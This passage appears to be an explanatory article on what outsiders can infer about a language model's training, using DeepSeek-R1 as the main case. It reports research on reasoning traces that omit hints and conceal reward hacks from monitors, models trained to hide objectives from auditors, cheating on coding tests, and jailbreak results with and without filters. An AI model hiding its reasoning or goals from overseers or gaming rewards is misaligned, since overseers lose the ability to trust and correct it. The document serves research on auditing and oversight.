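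If the developer doesn't disclose whether a model was distilled, comparing its word probabilities with the base model's gives some evidence. Imitation changes these probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement does. A tester with access to a suspected teacher can also check whether the teacher assigns unusually high probability to the model's responses. Neither check is conclusive if the model went through both kinds of training, as R1 did.

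Imitation may also explain part of the link between difficulty and trace length. R1's training data included short examples for trivial questions. To make them, DeepSeek showed DeepSeek-V3 a few simple sums with traces of two or three sentences and had it answer others in the same way. For greetings such as "hello", DeepSeek supplied no trace. R1 could therefore have copied its brevity on trivial questions from these examples, though DeepSeek presents its very short answer to 1+1 as an example of the model adapting its effort to the problem. R1-Zero never trained on these examples, so its traces for the same sums would show what the reward produced without them.

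### The voice of the trace

R1 reasons as "I", while R1-Zero writes "we" or avoids pronouns. R1's habit comes from the edited traces that DeepSeek used in the first stage of its training. Someone who saw only the outputs could easily mistake it for a sign that R1 was trained for helpfulness or had developed a sense of itself.

DeepSeek also shaped how traces refer to the user. In one of its published training examples, the user asks for a short poem with a given last line, and the trace opens with "Okay, I need to help the user", followed by a plan for the setting and the rhymes. A model trained on enough traces like this will write about helping people whether or not any reward favoured helpfulness.

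R1-Zero is the obvious comparison because it had no edited examples. A developer could test whether the first-person voice affects anything else by fine-tuning two copies of one base model on the same solutions, written in the first person for one copy and impersonally for the other. If both copies solved as many problems and refused the same requests, the voice would be only a matter of style.

Asking R1 about its training has the same problem. Its statements about itself are also partly learned from examples, because DeepSeek's fine-tuning data included a category it calls "self-cognition".

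### Filters outside the model

R1 looks much safer on DeepSeek's own service than when someone runs the downloaded weights. DeepSeek tested both setups on its 1,120 safety questions, first as written and then combined with jailbreak prompts. The last column shows what remains after subtracting unsafe answers and refusals.

| R1's responses (%) | Unsafe | Refused | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, weights alone | 25.2 | 5.6 | 69.2 |
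| Plain questions, with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 64.2 |
| Jailbreak prompts, weights alone | 85.9 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Jailbreak prompts, with filter | 4.3 | 87.3 | 8.4 |

Someone who tested only the service would conclude that DeepSeek had trained R1 to refuse about a quarter of these questions, but the model itself refuses about one in eighteen. The jailbreak results are even more misleading. Jailbreak prompts halve the rate of unsafe answers on the service, which makes R1 look very well trained against manipulation, but the model itself gives unsafe answers to six out of seven of the same prompts.

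The filter probably withdrew some safe answers along with the unsafe ones, and the unsafe rate doesn't measure that loss. On plain questions, refusals rose by 21.7 points while unsafe answers fell by only 16.7.

The filter also changes how R1 ranks against other models. On HarmBench, R1 scores 96.3 with the filter, the best of the six models DeepSeek compared, and 58.0 without it, the worst. Neither comparison is quite fair, because DeepSeek tested other companies' models with whatever filters those companies use. OpenAI's o1 refused 50.4% of the plain safety questions. DeepSeek presumes strict external controls caused this, but o1's training in OpenAI's safety policies could also have caused it, and outsiders can't switch off OpenAI's filters to find out.

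For an open-weight model, a tester can simply run the weights on the same questions with the same settings and compare the answers. With a closed model, a tester has to look for indirect signs. An answer that appears and then vanishes points to a filter, as does a refusal in exactly the same words on unrelated subjects. DeepSeek's filter flags messages by keyword, so rewording a request without changing its meaning should affect the filter more than the model.

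### What a trace leaves out

A model's reasoning trace can leave out what influenced its answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested for this by asking models the same multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Others pointed to something improper, such as an answer key the model shouldn't have seen. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned the hint.

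On average, R1's traces mentioned the hint in 39% of these cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 25%. The traces that omitted the hint were often longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic also tested how reinforcement learning affects this behaviour. Rewarding correct answers at first made the model mention hints in its traces more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. In another experiment, the researchers built six training environments in which a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The model learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

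A model can answer these questions without much working, so it could use a hint without mentioning it. The evaluation organisation METR later tested hints that took several steps to use, and found that the traces nearly always showed the model using them. A trace is therefore better evidence about hard calculations than about small influences on a judgement such as whether to refuse a request.

Training can make the omissions worse if the reward depends on what the trace contains. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes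 a passage from the report.

Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's output, while solution features that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that searched only for words associated with hacking would have shown a large improvement.

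In a similar Google run where the trace was no longer an input to the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the affected run. Even in the affected run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so the traces were less reliable but still had some value. Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

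The safety reward described in *DeepSeek-R1* covered the reasoning trace as well as the answer, so training deliberately put some pressure on R1's traces. A trace with no sign of harmful intent is therefore weaker evidence that the model has none if it comes from R1 than if it comes from R1-Zero, which was trained without that reward.

The safety reward probably put only mild pressure on R1's traces, because it applied briefly and the traces still often contain unsafe material that the answers leave out. Running Anthropic's hint test on R1-Zero and R1 would give a rough measure of the effect. Dev3 would be a better comparison than R1-Zero, because it had been trained on the edited examples but not yet with the safety reward. However, DeepSeek hasn't released Dev3.

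A developer may also not know that its model can shape its reasoning trace on request. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Google couldn't have run that benchmark before releasing the model, because it didn't exist yet.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

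Even a tester with perfect records of a model's behaviour couldn't work out the reward from them alone. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out the basic difficulty in 2000. A reward of zero for every action fits any observed behaviour, because every behaviour is then optimal.

GRPO also makes it impossible to recover the exact reward values from the trained model. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so a reward of 5 for right answers and −2 for wrong ones trains the model in the same way as a reward of 1 and 0. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 in both cases. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, since both rewards favour right answers.

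A more serious ambiguity concerns where the model started. For two responses to one prompt, A and B, the formula behind DPO implies this difference in reward:

$$r_A-r_B=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right]$$

Suppose a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The implied reward for refusing depends entirely on how often the model refused before the training in question:

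| Refusal rate before training | Implied reward for refusing, relative to complying |
|---|---|
| 20% | +0.36 |
| 80% | +0.08 |
| 90% | 0 |
| 95% | −0.07 |

The same outputs could come from training that strongly rewarded refusals, ignored them or discouraged them. Telling which happened requires comparing the model with its earlier checkpoint.

The calculation would be even less reliable for R1. It depends as much on $\beta$ as on the starting point, and DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001, which would make every figure in the table a hundred times smaller. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model every 400 steps during reinforcement learning for reasoning, so many small pushes in the same direction would look like one large reward.

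Different rewards can also give the same scores on every training prompt and different scores elsewhere. A reward for being right and a reward for matching the answer key are the same as long as the key has no mistakes. A reward for safe answers and a reward for answers that a guard model labels safe differ only where the guard is wrong. A tester can tell such rewards apart only with prompts on which they would favour different answers, such as a well-known problem whose published solution contains an error.

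The reward alone does not determine what a model learns. In Anthropic's experiment with cheating on coding tests, a model told that cheating was acceptable behaved differently elsewhere from one that was not told this, even though the tests rewarded the same cheating. Reconstructing the reward perfectly would therefore not have revealed the difference between the two models.

### Attempts to infer the reward

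Within these limits, inferring rewards from a model's outputs can still be useful. In 2024, Jared Joselowitz and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to small language models trained with RLHF to be less toxic. The best of their reconstructed reward models predicted human preferences with 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. New models trained on reconstructed rewards did about as well as the originals or better on toxicity benchmarks. They also found the ambiguity described above, in that more than one reward function could account for the behaviour.

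That case was favourable because the researchers knew the training had concerned toxicity and had to recover only one objective, which is fairly easy to recognise in text. R1's last stage, by contrast, combined rewards for correct answers, helpfulness, safety, format and language. Some of these favour the same responses, as when a correct answer is also the more helpful one, so researchers can't tell from the responses alone which reward produced them.

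An inferred reward is most useful as a prediction to test. If it implies that a model prefers long answers, for example, a tester can give the model pairs of answers that differ only in length. If the model chooses the longer answers, the inferred reward describes its behaviour on those pairs, but the developer might still have rewarded something else that correlated with length.

### Audits of models with hidden objectives

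In March 2025, Anthropic reported a more direct test of whether investigators can discover what a model's training taught it to pursue. To give a model a hidden objective, the researchers invented 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on made-up documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit some of the quirks and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited quirks that this second step had never rewarded, so it had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

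Four teams investigated the model without knowing anything about its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it.

The successful teams used several methods. One was to search the training data for suspicious material, which led to the documents about reward models. Another was to use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. Anthropic had trained the model to keep quiet about its objective when writing as the assistant, but the teams found that it would reveal the objective if made to write the user's side of the conversation. Ordinary chat services don't let customers do this, so even a method that relies only on outputs can depend on the kind of access an auditor has.

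Four teams are too few to show how much of the difference was due to access and how much to skill or luck. The exercise was also easier than a real audit in one respect. Its training data described the quirks in plain words, whereas a developer that accidentally rewards flattery will have no such description in its files.

The task is also hard for automated investigators. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI agent identified the same model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised the rate to 42%. A single run that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective.

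The benchmark AuditBench, published in 2026, extends the exercise to 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or secret loyalty to a country, and doesn't confess to it when asked. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. Stronger training against confessing also made audits harder. Whether an audit succeeds therefore depends on the training history that the auditor is trying to discover, and a failed audit may mean only that the developer used demonstrations.

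AuditBench's investigating agent did best with tools that only send prompts, particularly those that use other models to write varied prompts. This seems to conflict with the 2025 exercise, in which the team limited to prompts failed. One explanation is that the agent made poor use of the tools for looking inside the models, since some tools that worked well alone didn't help once the agent had to decide when to use them. The tasks also differ, since noticing that a model favours one country is easier than working out that many odd habits come from a single belief about reward models.

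### What further access adds

Each kind of access rules out different explanations:

| What the tester has | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The online service | How the product behaves | Whether the model or a filter is responsible |
| The weights | How the model behaves without a filter; which internal features are active | Which training stage caused the behaviour |
| Checkpoints before and after a stage | What changed during that stage | Which of the stage's rewards or examples changed it |
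| Training examples and prompts | What the model could have imitated, and which subjects the training covered | What the rewards favoured |
| Reward rules and reward models | What earned a high score | What the model learned from it |

Researchers can use the weights DeepSeek released to see the effect of the external filter and to compare R1's style with R1-Zero's. They would need the missing checkpoints and the two reward models to separate the effects of the last stage's rewards.

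An experiment at Google DeepMind illustrates what a developer can learn from its own checkpoints. The interpretability team took pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and applied supervised fine-tuning with Gemini's usual mixture of examples. It then compared them with the released models, which had also undergone reinforcement learning and the rest of Google's training.

The tests covered much more than refusals. They included dilemmas in which a model could make a misaligned choice, harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful. In a programming task, the model had to speed up an algorithm and could cheat on the timing. The team also ran 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users and used other models to look for unwanted behaviour in both the reasoning and the answers.

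The fine-tuned versions and the released models behaved very similarly. The team concludes, contrary to its expectations, that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together. An outsider who saw only the released models, and knew they had been through reinforcement learning, might well have attributed their refusals or cheating to it.

The team doesn't extend the finding to other families of models, and the finding may not hold for R1, whose training used different examples and rewards. Distillation could also confound the finding. If an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning wrote some of the examples in Gemini's mixture, as Dev2 wrote most of the reasoning examples for Dev3, the fine-tuned versions could have picked up the effects of reinforcement learning through those examples. To rule that out, the team would need to trace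 who or what wrote the examples and repeat the fine-tuning without those that came from such a model.
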